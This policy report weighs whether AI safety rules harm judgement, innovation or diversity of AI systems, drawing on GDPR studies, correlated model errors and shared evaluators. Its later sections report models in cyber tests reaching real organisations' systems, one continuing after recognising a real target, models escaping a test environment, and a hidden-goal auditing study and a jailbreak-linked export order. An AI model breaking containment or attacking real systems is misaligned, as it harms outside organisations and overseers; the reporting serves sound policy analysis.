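| Aim | 60% | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Both | 80% | 50% | 77% | 65% |

With these figures, the critics would be right that the checklist makes people worse at finding novel faults. The checklist would still be better than the aim alone if fewer than half of all faults were novel and both kinds did equal harm. If the group with both instructions did as well as in the table, a regulator could keep the checklist and add an open question. If the checklist group caught as many novel faults as the others, the claim that set procedures weaken judgement would be wrong for this task.

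The trial would need about 155 reviewers in each group, each checking summaries with four novel faults among them, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 40%. This assumes that some reviewers are moderately better than others at finding all kinds of fault. The planted faults must also be rare, perhaps eight in 200 summaries, because people who see errors constantly stay more alert than they would at work. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-ray pictures their screeners see. Researchers should also count the correct summaries that reviewers reject, since someone who rejects everything will catch every fault.

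To look for lasting loss of skill, researchers could keep the three groups working under their existing instructions for six months, then test everyone on notes without AI or a checklist. All three groups would have used AI equally, so any difference between them would have to come from their instructions.

Developers' safety teams could take a similar test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. Researchers could hide different faults in several models, give some teams a set of required tests, and let other teams spend the same number of hours however they chose. A fair comparison would need dozens of teams, probably from several companies. If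 the teams with required tests found fewer of the faults that those tests didn't cover, that would be the first direct evidence that compliance work displaces thought in AI safety.

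## Whether safety rules suppress beneficial innovation

Compliance takes money and time, and critics say it delays useful products or prevents their release. Their best evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which took effect in May 2018. Far fewer new apps appeared afterwards, and American investors backed fewer European start-ups. Researchers who looked for similar effects from the EU AI Act have mostly found much less, but they studied years in which hardly any company had to obey it yet.

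### How a rule can keep a product off the market

A start-up that expects a new product to bring in $1 million and cost $800,000 to build would drop it if complying with a rule cost another $300,000. A large company that could sell $50 million of the same product would hardly notice the extra cost. The three American state laws avoid most of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but the EU's high-risk duties will cover small firms too.

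Delay does more harm in AI than in most industries because products become outdated quickly. If a developer will replace a model after a year, a six-month delay removes half of its useful life. The same delay removes only 2.5% of the useful life of a medicine that stays in use for 20 years.

Uncertainty about a coming rule can stop a project that would be worth doing on average. Suppose a company can spend $10 million on a product that will earn $15 million, and the rule will cost it either nothing or $8 million, with equal chances. If it starts now, its expected profit is $1 million. If it waits until the rule is settled, it can go ahead only in the good case, and its expected profit is $2.5 million, less whatever it loses by being late, so it will probably wait. If it knew the rule would cost $4 million, it would expect the same $1 million profit and could start at once. A vague standard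 may therefore do more damage in this way than a fixed rule with the same average cost.

A threshold gives firms a reason to stay below it, but for AI developers the reason is often weak. Suppose the yearly audit in Illinois costs $2 million, and a developer keeps 10 cents of each extra dollar of revenue. It needs $20 million in extra revenue to pay for the audit, so it would be better off earning just under $500 million than between $500 million and about $520 million. But a developer whose revenue doubles every year passes through that range in about three weeks, so it has little reason to stop growing to avoid the audit.

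The EU's computing threshold is easier to avoid because developers choose the size of each training run. A developer planning to use 1.05 × 10²⁵ operations can escape the presumption of systemic risk by cutting the run by 5%, while one planning 5 × 10²⁵ would have to cut it by 80%. Avoidance should therefore be most common among models that would only slightly exceed the threshold, where the public loses least from it.

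### The missing apps

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. In the quarter when the GDPR took effect, 600,000 apps left the store, compared with about 100,000 in a normal quarter. The number of apps on offer fell by about a third, from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to fewer than 2 million a year later.

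After the GDPR took effect, the number of new apps per quarter was 47% lower than before. This drop matters more than the loss of a third of all apps, which critics often quote. The apps that left had accounted for only about 3% of use, and many of their developers had stopped updating them, so losing them did little harm.

How much users lost depends on whether developers can tell in advance which apps will succeed. If they can, a costly rule stops only apps that nobody would have wanted. Before the GDPR, about 20 of every 100 new apps reached 10,000 installations within a year, and about five reached 100,000. Afterwards, only 53 apps appeared for every 100 that would have appeared before. About 11 of those 53 reached 10,000 installations, and three reached 100,000. The number of successful apps fell almost as sharply as the number of unsuccessful ones, so developers were evidently poor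 at predicting which apps would succeed.

Janßen and colleagues used a demand model to estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps, after accounting for substitution between apps. The estimated loss falls to 17.5% if developers can predict an app's success slightly, an assumption that fits the data on successful apps better, or to about 13% if apps are much closer substitutes than the model assumes.

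The loss of apps came with a gain in privacy. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% before the law took effect to 44% after, though part of that fall continued an earlier trend. Janßen and colleagues value the privacy gain at $1 to $11 per user a year and the loss of apps at $29. However, they have little confidence in their dollar estimate of what apps are worth to users. If the true value were less than 28% of that estimate, the store would have had too many apps before the GDPR, and losing some of them would not have been a loss to society.

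### Whether the GDPR caused the fall

The study's main weakness is that it has no proper comparison group. The GDPR protects people in the EU wherever a developer is based, so developers everywhere had a reason to react. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers left Google's app store, compared with 38% to 50% for developers in each of Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan. One would expect these similar rates if the law had worldwide effects, but also if Google had been clearing out its store.

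Google removed more than 700,000 apps in 2017 for breaking its policies, but Janßen and colleagues argue that this was too early to explain the sudden exits of spring 2018. They also found that 30% of apps asking for sensitive permissions left within a quarter, compared with 16% of apps asking for none. This is good evidence that privacy law played a part. But 16% is still about four times the normal rate, so even apps with little private data to protect left unusually often. Some may have left because the GDPR's paperwork applied to them too, and others for reasons unrelated to the law.

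The decline in new apps is harder to attribute to Google, because Apple's store had a similar decline. But in both stores it began in the second half of 2017, months before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been anticipating the regulation, as Janßen and colleagues believe, or the market may have been becoming saturated.

In an October 2019 survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch a finished app. These answers show directly that the law kept some products off the market, but not how many, because the survey missed developers who had given up altogether.

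The GDPR is also weak evidence against fixed rules, since many of its requirements are flexible standards. For example, developers must protect data "by design and by default", and courts decide later what that means. In the survey, 36% of respondents complained of not knowing the details of the law. One had removed several small apps partly because the legal situation was so unclear, and more precise rules might have saved some of them.

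### American money for European start-ups

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compares investment in European and American start-ups from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to American start-ups, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The declines were largest for new companies and those that depend on data. NBER's summary of the paper, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), puts the loss at about $1.6 billion a year from a sample of 97,717 deals, and adds that American investors' pullback eased over time.

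European investors' deals in Europe fell by 13% on the same comparison. A fall that large would be serious, but the data are too noisy to tell whether it was real or due to chance.

If Americans moved their money from Europe to the United States, the comparison exaggerates Europe's loss. Suppose they had been making 100 deals in Europe and 400 at home, then moved ten of the European deals home. European deals would fall by 10% and American deals would rise by 2.5%, so Europe's fall relative to the United States would be about 12%. The exaggeration is small, and an earlier study by three of the same economists makes it less worrying. That study found a major fall relative to the rest of the world as well as to the United States, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds*.

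A second problem is that something else might have driven investors out of Europe in 2018. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) address this in a revised version of their paper by also comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't. If Europe had become less attractive overall, both kinds should have suffered. Instead, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries relative to the others.

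That design is stronger, but the 19.2% figure measures something narrower than lost funding. The earlier version had found that Americans more often joined deals led by European investors, perhaps because a local partner understood the law. If a start-up used to raise $5 million from an American fund and now raises the same amount from an American and a German fund together, it counts as a loss in that figure. The earlier version also acknowledges that two of its authors received support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group, which readers should know but which is no reason to reject the result.

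Together, the two GDPR studies are fairly strong evidence that a demanding law can reduce the number of new products and investment in them. Their estimates of the size of the loss are much less reliable.

### Two per cent of the gap

The EU spends a smaller share of its income on research and development than the United States, and by 2023 the gap was 1.4% of GDP. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a discussion paper from the London School of Economics, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) use data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023 and attribute only 1.7% of this gap to regulation. They find that Europe's divided capital markets, its mix of industries and its lower public spending on research each explain far more.

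The estimate could be anywhere between −4% and about 10% of the gap. Europe's economy produces about €17 trillion a year, so even 1.7% of the gap would be about €4 billion of research annually, and the upper limit would be about €23 billion.

The measure of regulation also fits the question poorly. It is a general index of countries' barriers to competition, such as licences for shops and professions. It captures little of the GDPR and none of the AI Act, which the EU adopted a year after the data end. The calculation also treats the supply of venture capital as a separate cause. But if the GDPR drove investors away, as Jia and colleagues found, some of the harm from regulation would appear as a shortage of venture capital. Public research spending unsurprisingly helps to explain total research spending, which includes it. The 2% figure is a good answer to people who blame regulation for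 most of Europe's lag, but it can't show what a particular safety rule would do.

Tomić and Dragičević also counted applications to the European Patent Office. Between 2016–20 and 2021, the average yearly number of AI patents grew by 98% for EU applicants and 79% for American ones. But in 2021 the AI Act was only a proposal, published by the European Commission that April. The EU was also spending heavily on AI and computer chips, and Tomić and Dragičević admit they can't separate the effect of the rules from that of the spending.

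The GDPR's effect is easier to isolate because the regulation came without a matching subsidy. Patents in computer security and encryption, which help firms protect data, grew by 23% in the EU and 47% in the United States. But when Tomić and Dragičević counted only patents with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three countries, which they treat as the better patents, growth was 71% in the EU and 44% in the United States. This filter may simply favour Europe, because inventors in nearby European cities are often in different countries, while inventors across the United States all count as coming from one.

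They also compared the EU's share of such patents with that of a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had followed the same path before 2018. The EU fell 4.6 percentage points behind. They correctly call this gap statistically insignificant, but the test could hardly have come out otherwise. It ranks the EU among 12 economies, so even the most extreme result possible would occur by chance one time in twelve, or about 8%, which is above the usual 5% limit.

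### After the AI Act's announcement

Medical devices are a better place to look for harm from the AI Act, because they are easy to count and plainly valuable. The trade association COCIR warned that the Act as first proposed would raise the compliance costs of AI devices by 30–40%, and that assessing a device would take three times as long in the EU as in the United States. Its members would pay those costs, so it had an interest in forecasting high ones.

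Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined six years of data on approved devices, patents and venture funding. They found no sustained, statistically significant change after the Act's announcement, except in OECD data, where average values for EU and other countries differed. Device makers evidently didn't leave Europe in response to the announcement. But the duties for AI in regulated products don't start until August 2028, so the forecast may still be right.

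Start-ups may have reacted sooner. An un-peer-reviewed master's thesis from Milan compared more than 55,000 AI start-ups and found that the number founded in the EU fell relative to the United States after the April 2021 proposal. The comparison ends in 2023, by which time American start-ups were benefiting from the surge in AI investment after ChatGPT. That could explain part of the difference.

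### Why the studies disagree

| Study | What the researchers counted | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janßen and colleagues | New apps in Google's store | Before and after the GDPR took effect | Down 47% |
| Jia and colleagues | European deals led by American investors | Before and after the GDPR took effect | Down 21% relative to American start-ups |
| Tomić and Dragičević | Research spending in 33 countries | 2005–2023 | Regulation in general explains about 2% of the EU–US gap |
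| Tomić and Dragičević | AI patent applications | 2016–20 and 2021 | Up 98% in the EU, 79% in the US |
| Graham and Nur Akcan | AI medical devices, patents and funding | Before and after the AI Act's announcement | No sustained change in most of the data |

Much of the disagreement is about timing. The EU passed the GDPR in April 2016, but new apps kept appearing at the usual rate for more than a year, and apps left the market in large numbers only when the law took effect in 2018. A researcher who stopped collecting data in early 2017 would have found no effect and might have concluded that the law was harmless. Studies of the AI Act's announcement are similarly early, so they could miss effects that appear later.

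Privacy law also differs from safety law in how it affects income. About two-thirds of app revenue came from advertising, and the GDPR restricted the personal data that makes advertising valuable. In the German survey, 38% of developers who relied on advertisements said their income had fallen. A required safety test costs money but doesn't restrict a company's source of income. Most app makers are also tiny compared with a developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on one training run. The 47% figure is therefore a poor guide to frontier AI. It may be a better guide to small companies that build hiring software, which will soon have to meet the EU's high-risk duties.

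The researchers also counted different things. The GDPR could easily have reduced the number of games and torch apps in an app store while increasing the number of encryption patents, because companies needed encryption to comply. The first effect would appear in Janßen's data and the second in Tomić and Dragičević's. Neither count measures how much a product is worth to its users. Janßen and colleagues come closest, with their figures on installations and use. This is the main reason their study deserves more weight than the others.

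### An order that nobody could follow as written

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's staff, from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards.

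The order targeted foreigners and took effect at once, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains. The company therefore switched both models off for everyone, including its American customers.

This was an emergency order to one company, not a general law, but it had the form of a fixed rule, since whether someone is a foreign national is a yes-or-no question that no judge has to weigh. Drivers can follow a speed limit because their cars have speedometers, but Anthropic had no comparable way to check its users' nationality. With a few months' notice, it could have asked users for passports, though this would have reduced their privacy. If the order had instead required reasonable steps against attackers who used the weakness, Anthropic could have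 kept most customers connected.

The suspension did some damage, but only briefly. The public lost access to the models for 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), although some government-approved organisations got Mythos 5 back earlier. Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, so they lost only the new models' improvements. That loss may have been considerable for security companies. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes their frustration at losing access just as such models were about to change how firms find and repair weaknesses in software.

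Some of the loss may last longer. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model and advertised that no border could cut customers off from it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, see this and two similar releases as responses to the order, and think the order taught foreign customers not to rely on American AI. Z.ai couldn't have trained the model overnight, so the order could have affected only the timing and advertising of the release. But customers who have lost a service without warning have good reason to arrange a substitute.

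Officials haven't published the evidence behind the export control order, so nobody outside the government can say what harm it prevented. They lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. If those commitments were enough then, demanding them on 12 June might also have been enough, and would have disrupted customers much less.

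According to LBC, Anthropic claimed that applying the same standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new model GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That was a request rather than a fixed rule, but it also kept a product from most customers.

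### Rules that create a market

Supporters of regulation reply that a good rule can lead developers to build products they otherwise wouldn't. Suppose half of the AI tools offered to hospitals are safe and worth $100,000 each, and half are unsafe and worth $20,000. Hospitals can't tell them apart, so they will pay no more than the average, $60,000. If a safe tool costs $70,000 to build, nobody builds one, and soon only the unsafe tools are left. If a rule keeps unsafe tools off the market, hospitals can pay $100,000 for a tool knowing it is safe. A careful developer can then spend $20,000 on compliance and still make a $10,000 profit.

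Whether safety rules suppress beneficial innovation depends on whether the test behind them can tell safe tools from unsafe ones. If the test were as weak as the one behind the TRUSTe privacy seal, hospitals would pay more for the same bad products.

Economists call a broader version of this argument the Porter hypothesis, after Michael Porter, who applied it to environmental law. Tomić and Dragičević summarise the research, which gives some support to the modest claim that well-designed rules lead firms to innovate. The stronger claim, that these innovations leave firms better off than they would have been without the rules, is still disputed. Rules can also help by convincing firms that a market will last, or by giving them one standard to build to instead of several national ones.

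The app data show little sign that the GDPR made people trust apps more. If it had, people should have used the remaining new apps enough to make up for the missing ones. Use per app did rise, but total use of new apps fell by 32%.

The EU's rules for crypto-assets had a more encouraging result. *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding* (Soares, 2026), a master's thesis, compared European cryptocurrency start-ups with similar firms in California, Hong Kong and Singapore. The rules raised the European firms' quarterly funding 7–9% above what it would otherwise have been. The whole gain went to established companies, while funding for young ones didn't change significantly. This is consistent with clear rules reassuring investors, and also with small firms finding them hard to afford. A student thesis about an industry notorious for fraud is weak evidence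 about AI, though AI buyers, like crypto buyers, often have trouble telling good products from bad.

Graylin and Rosenwasser point to China, where developers must pass a security assessment before they release an AI service to the public. By the end of 2025, more than 700 generative models had completed the official filing. This shows that a country can review models before release and still have a fast-moving industry. It doesn't show that the review had no effect on innovation, because nobody knows how many models Chinese developers would have released without it.

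### Weighing lost products against avoided harm

Counting the products a rule stopped doesn't show whether the rule did harm. The table gives invented figures for what the public would lose if a rule stopped 300 of 1,000 planned AI products.

| Products that never appeared | Number | Benefit of each | Harm from each | Net loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly used | 280 | $10,000 | None | $2.8 million |
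| Useful | 15 | $2 million | None | $30 million |
| Very useful | 1 | $60 million | None | $60 million |
| Harmful | 4 | $1 million | $20 million | −$76 million |

The public is worse off by about $17 million, almost entirely because of a single product. If one of the 280 unpopular products had been a fifth harmful one, the public would have come out slightly ahead. Neither result includes the cost of compliance for the 700 products that did appear. When the figures are this uneven, a researcher who samples 50 missing products could easily miss the only two or three that matter.

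Researchers can estimate the value of lost products better than by simply counting them. Before the EU's duties for hiring software start in December 2027, they could ask developers what they plan to launch, then ask again a year later what they dropped and why. They could also use Janßen and colleagues' measure, the number of new products that reach many users, to compare fields with and without the new duties.

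Delays are easier to value, because people elsewhere are already using the product. In 2024 Apple held back its new AI features from the EU, and they reached European iPhones about five months after American ones. American use during those months gives a rough idea of what Europeans missed, and American complaints and accidents show what they were spared. Researchers also have to check which law caused the delay. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, which is a competition law, not an AI safety law.

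A cluster of models just under the EU's computing threshold should likewise be judged by how much each model was scaled back, as well as by the number of models. Twenty models that each used 5% less computing power than planned would matter less than one model cut to a fifth of its planned size.

Critics are right about a safety rule if successful products become rarer or arrive later where it applies, and the lost benefit exceeds the harm avoided. To blame the rule's fixed form, they must also show that an equally strict but flexible standard would have left the public better off. The GDPR, which has many open-ended duties, gives little reason to expect that.

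## Whether common rules make AI systems fail together

A rule can make each AI system safer and still make it more likely that several fail at once. This happens if developers meet the rule by adopting the same safeguard, because whatever gets past it in one system will probably get past it in the others.

### How safer systems can fail together more often

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to check prescriptions for dangerous doses, and the pharmacy checks them again with another firm's system. Each system misses 5% of dangerous prescriptions. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of dangerous prescriptions get past both systems.

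Now a regulator makes both firms add the same safeguard, and each system then misses only 2%. Call this chance of failure *p*. The misses are no longer independent, because both systems miss whatever the safeguard misses. Their correlation *r* is 0 if the systems fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both fail is:

*p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

If *p* is 2% and *r* is 0.5, this comes to about 1%. Each system makes fewer than half as many mistakes as before, but about 100 in every 10,000 dangerous prescriptions now get past both, up from 25.

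The correlation can be 0.5 even if the two systems aren't near copies, as long as their shared safeguard breaks down on 1% of dangerous prescriptions, which both systems then miss, and each system misses another 1% for its own reasons. The effect is far larger with more systems. Ten independent systems that each fail 5% of the time would all fail together in about one in ten trillion cases, while ten systems that shared this safeguard would do so in about one in a hundred.

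The table shows how much the result depends on the starting point and on the quality of the safeguard.

| Situation | Each system fails | Correlation | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safeguards, independent failures | 5% | 0 | 0.25% |
| Separate safeguards, failures already somewhat alike | 5% | 0.3 | 1.7% |
| Common safeguard | 2% | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| Common safeguard, failures only weakly linked | 2% | 0.1 | 0.24% |
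| Excellent common safeguard, failures always shared | 0.2% | 1 | 0.2% |

If the two systems' failures already had a correlation above about 0.16, the common safeguard would make joint failure less likely. A safeguard that makes each system fail rarely enough can't make joint failure more likely, since two systems can't both fail more often than one of them does.

### When joint failure matters more than the average

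The patient in the example is hurt only if both systems miss the dose, so the common safeguard quadruples the harm. If the two systems instead checked different patients' prescriptions, neither would back up the other. Only their average miss rate would then matter, and the safeguard would cut the harm by 60%.

Many cases lie between these two. Suppose two hospitals in one town use AI systems to schedule emergency patients. If one system fails, the other hospital takes the patients, but if both fail, the patients have nowhere to go. Over 10,000 shifts, with the same failure rates, the safeguard reduces the number in which exactly one system fails from 950 to 196 but raises the number in which both fail from 25 to 102. Because it prevents 754 single failures and adds 77 double ones, the town is worse off only if a double failure does more than about ten times as much damage as a single one.

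If an employer's or lender's software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant may still be accepted elsewhere, unless the software used there makes the same mistake.

### Which rules create the link

If a law requires every chatbot to use the same filter, one trick that beats the filter works on all of them. The risk of shared failure is lower if the law only requires chatbots to refuse 98% of dangerous requests, because developers can meet that target in different ways. A required test carries a risk somewhere between the two, because developers who tune their models to the same test may all neglect the same things outside it.

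Flexible standards can also make systems more alike. Once a court accepts one company's safeguard as "reasonable care", other companies' lawyers will probably recommend copying it. The risk of systems failing together comes mainly from prescribing or endorsing a method, which fixed rules do more often than flexible standards.

The three American state laws don't prescribe particular safeguards, though the EU's harmonised standards may do so once they exist. So there is no evidence yet that AI law has made systems fail together.

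### How alike AI models' mistakes already are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to another 14,000. When two models both got a question wrong in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. In the second set, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for guessing.

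Models from the same company agreed more often, but in the second set accuracy mattered much more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers about 13.5 percentage points more often than two average models. Having the same maker added only about two points. Competing developers' models may therefore become more alike simply because they are all becoming more accurate.

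Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real CVs, in which each of 20 employers interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, and good recruiters would all have rejected them too, so not all of the 20% were rejected by mistake.

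The same study found a problem with letting one AI model grade others, as regulators might do. A model acting as a judge will mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. If every developer had to pass a test graded by the same model, the mistakes that model misses would affect every result.

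Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, all since settled. The average correlation between the errors of any two models was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors cuts the squared error by two-thirds if the errors are independent, but by only about 15% at a correlation of 0.77, so someone who asks all three models gains little over asking one.

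Part of that correlation is unavoidable, however. If two forecasters both correctly give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both are wrong by 70 points in the same direction, although neither made a mistake. This can't explain all of the correlation, because the crowd of human forecasters on the website Metaculus did much better on the same questions, which suggests that the models also shared some avoidable errors. The three models are also old now.

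Spiro found no clear sign that people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, human forecasts moved towards the AI models' predictions, but their movement towards the truth accounted for this shift. The study was too small to rule out a modest influence.

These similarities come from developers training their models on much of the same internet text with similar methods, not from any safety rule. This weakens the critics' case, because a common safeguard does less damage, or none, when the systems were not independent anyway.

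### What counts as independence

It is still disputed how alike the models are. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two collections of multiple-choice answers and found that most of the excess agreement could disappear. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper, so he is challenging his own result.

Two models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose half the questions on a test are easy and half are hard, and each model misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each model then misses 30% overall. From that figure alone, one would expect both to miss the same question 9% of the time. In fact they both miss 13%, even if the models' answers to any given question are unconnected.

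When Jo and colleagues adjusted for question difficulty in this way, the excess agreement shrank considerably, and some pairs of models appeared slightly less alike than expected by chance. But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question counted as hard if many models got it wrong. If every model had the same blind spot, the questions it affected would count as hard, and the models would appear independent.

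A second experiment shows that comparing only similar models can hide their similarity. OpenAI's models hardly seemed alike, beyond what difficulty explained, until the researchers added other companies' models to the comparison. The researchers can't say whether the models in that collection are independent or too uniform for their similarity to show. They also prove that a sufficiently elaborate baseline can explain any pattern of agreement without assuming the models are dependent, so anyone looking for excess agreement has to justify the baseline first.

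Why both systems missed the wrong prescription makes no difference to the patient, and the formula for joint failure uses the total correlation, including the part due to hard cases. But the reason matters when deciding whether to blame a rule. If both systems miss a rare drug interaction because it is hard to detect, they might still miss it if the regulator let each firm choose its own safeguard.

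### The banks and their highly rated securities

Critics of common safety rules often cite the capital rules that banks followed before the 2008 financial crisis. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or the public have to. Under the international rules agreed in Basel in 1988, a bank needed capital worth at least 8% of its assets, but assets that regulators considered safer counted for less than their full value.

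Under bank capital rules, an ordinary home loan counted at half its value, so a bank with $100 million in home loans needed $4 million in capital. From 2002, American regulators counted many securities made from bundles of loans at a fifth of their value if they had one of the two highest credit ratings. A bank with $100 million in such securities, backed by the same kind of home loans, needed $1.6 million in capital. When house prices fell across the country, many of these securities lost value at the same time.

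In *Engineering the Financial Crisis* (2011), Jeffrey Friedman and Wladimir Kraus blame bank capital rules for the 2008 crisis. They argue that banks left to themselves would have made different bets, some right and some wrong. A rule that favours one kind of asset pushes all the banks towards it, so if the regulator has misjudged that asset, they all make the same mistake.

*Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much across Banks?* (2014), by Erel, Nadauld and Stulz, looks at which American banks bought the securities. The typical bank held very few, and those that held many tended to be active in packaging loans into securities. Since these banks faced the same capital rule, the rule alone can't explain why a few bought so much. Lehman Brothers, whose collapse turned the crisis into a panic, was an investment bank and wasn't subject to the 2002 rule.

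The capital rules probably still contributed to the crisis by making one kind of asset cheaper to hold, but economists haven't agreed on how much. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, in *Securitization without Risk Transfer* (2013), found that large banks had moved assets into separate vehicles that needed far less capital, while guaranteeing the investors against loss. Banks evidently arranged their business around the rules.

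The banking case also shows how a rule can spread an evaluator's mistakes. Regulators tied capital requirements to credit ratings, so the judgement of a few rating agencies affected how much capital thousands of banks had to hold. The agencies overrated many mortgage securities, whose issuers paid them. In 2010 Congress ordered American regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules.

### One evaluator and four AI developers

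In 2026 a mistake at a single testing company let AI models from four developers reach the computers of real organisations. The company, Irregular, measures how well unreleased models can carry out cyberattacks. In its tests, a model must find information hidden in a simulated network. Developers turn off some safeguards so that the test shows what the model can really do. The tests involved in the mistake should have had no internet access, but they did.

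Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models gained access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the partner that built the tests, noticed until late July. Anthropic later counted a fourth incident, also in a test built by Irregular, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

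OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website during a test by Irregular because the fictional target happened to share its name. A day later, Meta attributed a breach by one of its models to "a misconfiguration by Irregular", in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google saw no need to announce this earlier because its safety checks had worked as intended.

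Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that the public disclosures all refer to one underlying issue in a single test scenario, and that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. But Anthropic says its first three incidents involved three different scenarios. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one.

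The containment failed for all four developers, but their models then behaved differently. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer Anthropic research model stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. Each company had trained its own models, and that training limited the damage in some cases after the shared barrier failed. Anthropic warns against reading much into the difference between its models, because nobody designed the incidents as an experiment.

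The attack on Hugging Face was a separate event in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, whereas Irregular had left its own open. More incidents took place at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given models internet access to make its tests realistic. It identified 19 actions that went beyond the test's limits. OpenAI says two involved its own model and the rest another developer's. Models from different developers can therefore cause similar trouble even when testers don't repeat Irregular's mistake, partly because the models have all become better at finding ways to complete a task.

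No law required these tests or told the developers to hire Irregular. Even the EU AI Act, which requires testing, lets developers choose the tests and the testers. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the tests as their own pre-release practice. The incidents show the danger of relying on one evaluator, but regulation didn't cause them.

Regulation could still cause something similar, because few organisations have the expertise for audits like those Illinois will require. Suppose each evaluator has a 5% chance of making a serious mistake in a given year. If ten developers each use a different evaluator, on average one developer will be affected every two years, and all ten will almost never be affected in the same year. If they all use the same evaluator, the average is the same, but there is a 5% chance each year that all ten will be affected at once.

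A shared evaluator also has an advantage, because a discovery by one client can warn the others. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each developer had used a separate evaluator that made its own mistake, Anthropic's discovery would have revealed nothing specific about the others. But Irregular responded by cutting off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). If realistic tests need that access, as Irregular argues, several developers' tests became less realistic at the same time.

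### Requiring systems to differ

Defenders of regulation can answer that a law can require variety as easily as sameness. Nuclear regulators already do this. In February 1983, both circuit breakers that should have shut down a reactor at Salem, New Jersey, failed to open automatically, and an operator had to shut it down by hand. The next year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted a fixed rule to prevent joint failure, requiring reactors of this type to have certain backup equipment that was "diverse" from the main shutdown system.

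A legislature could require a second evaluator to test each AI model, or cap any one evaluator's share of the market. It could also reserve part of each evaluation for tests that the evaluator chooses, so that developers couldn't all prepare for the same ones. Elon Musk has proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed common safety standards for the leading labs, which could make testing more uniform if they prescribed methods as well as results.

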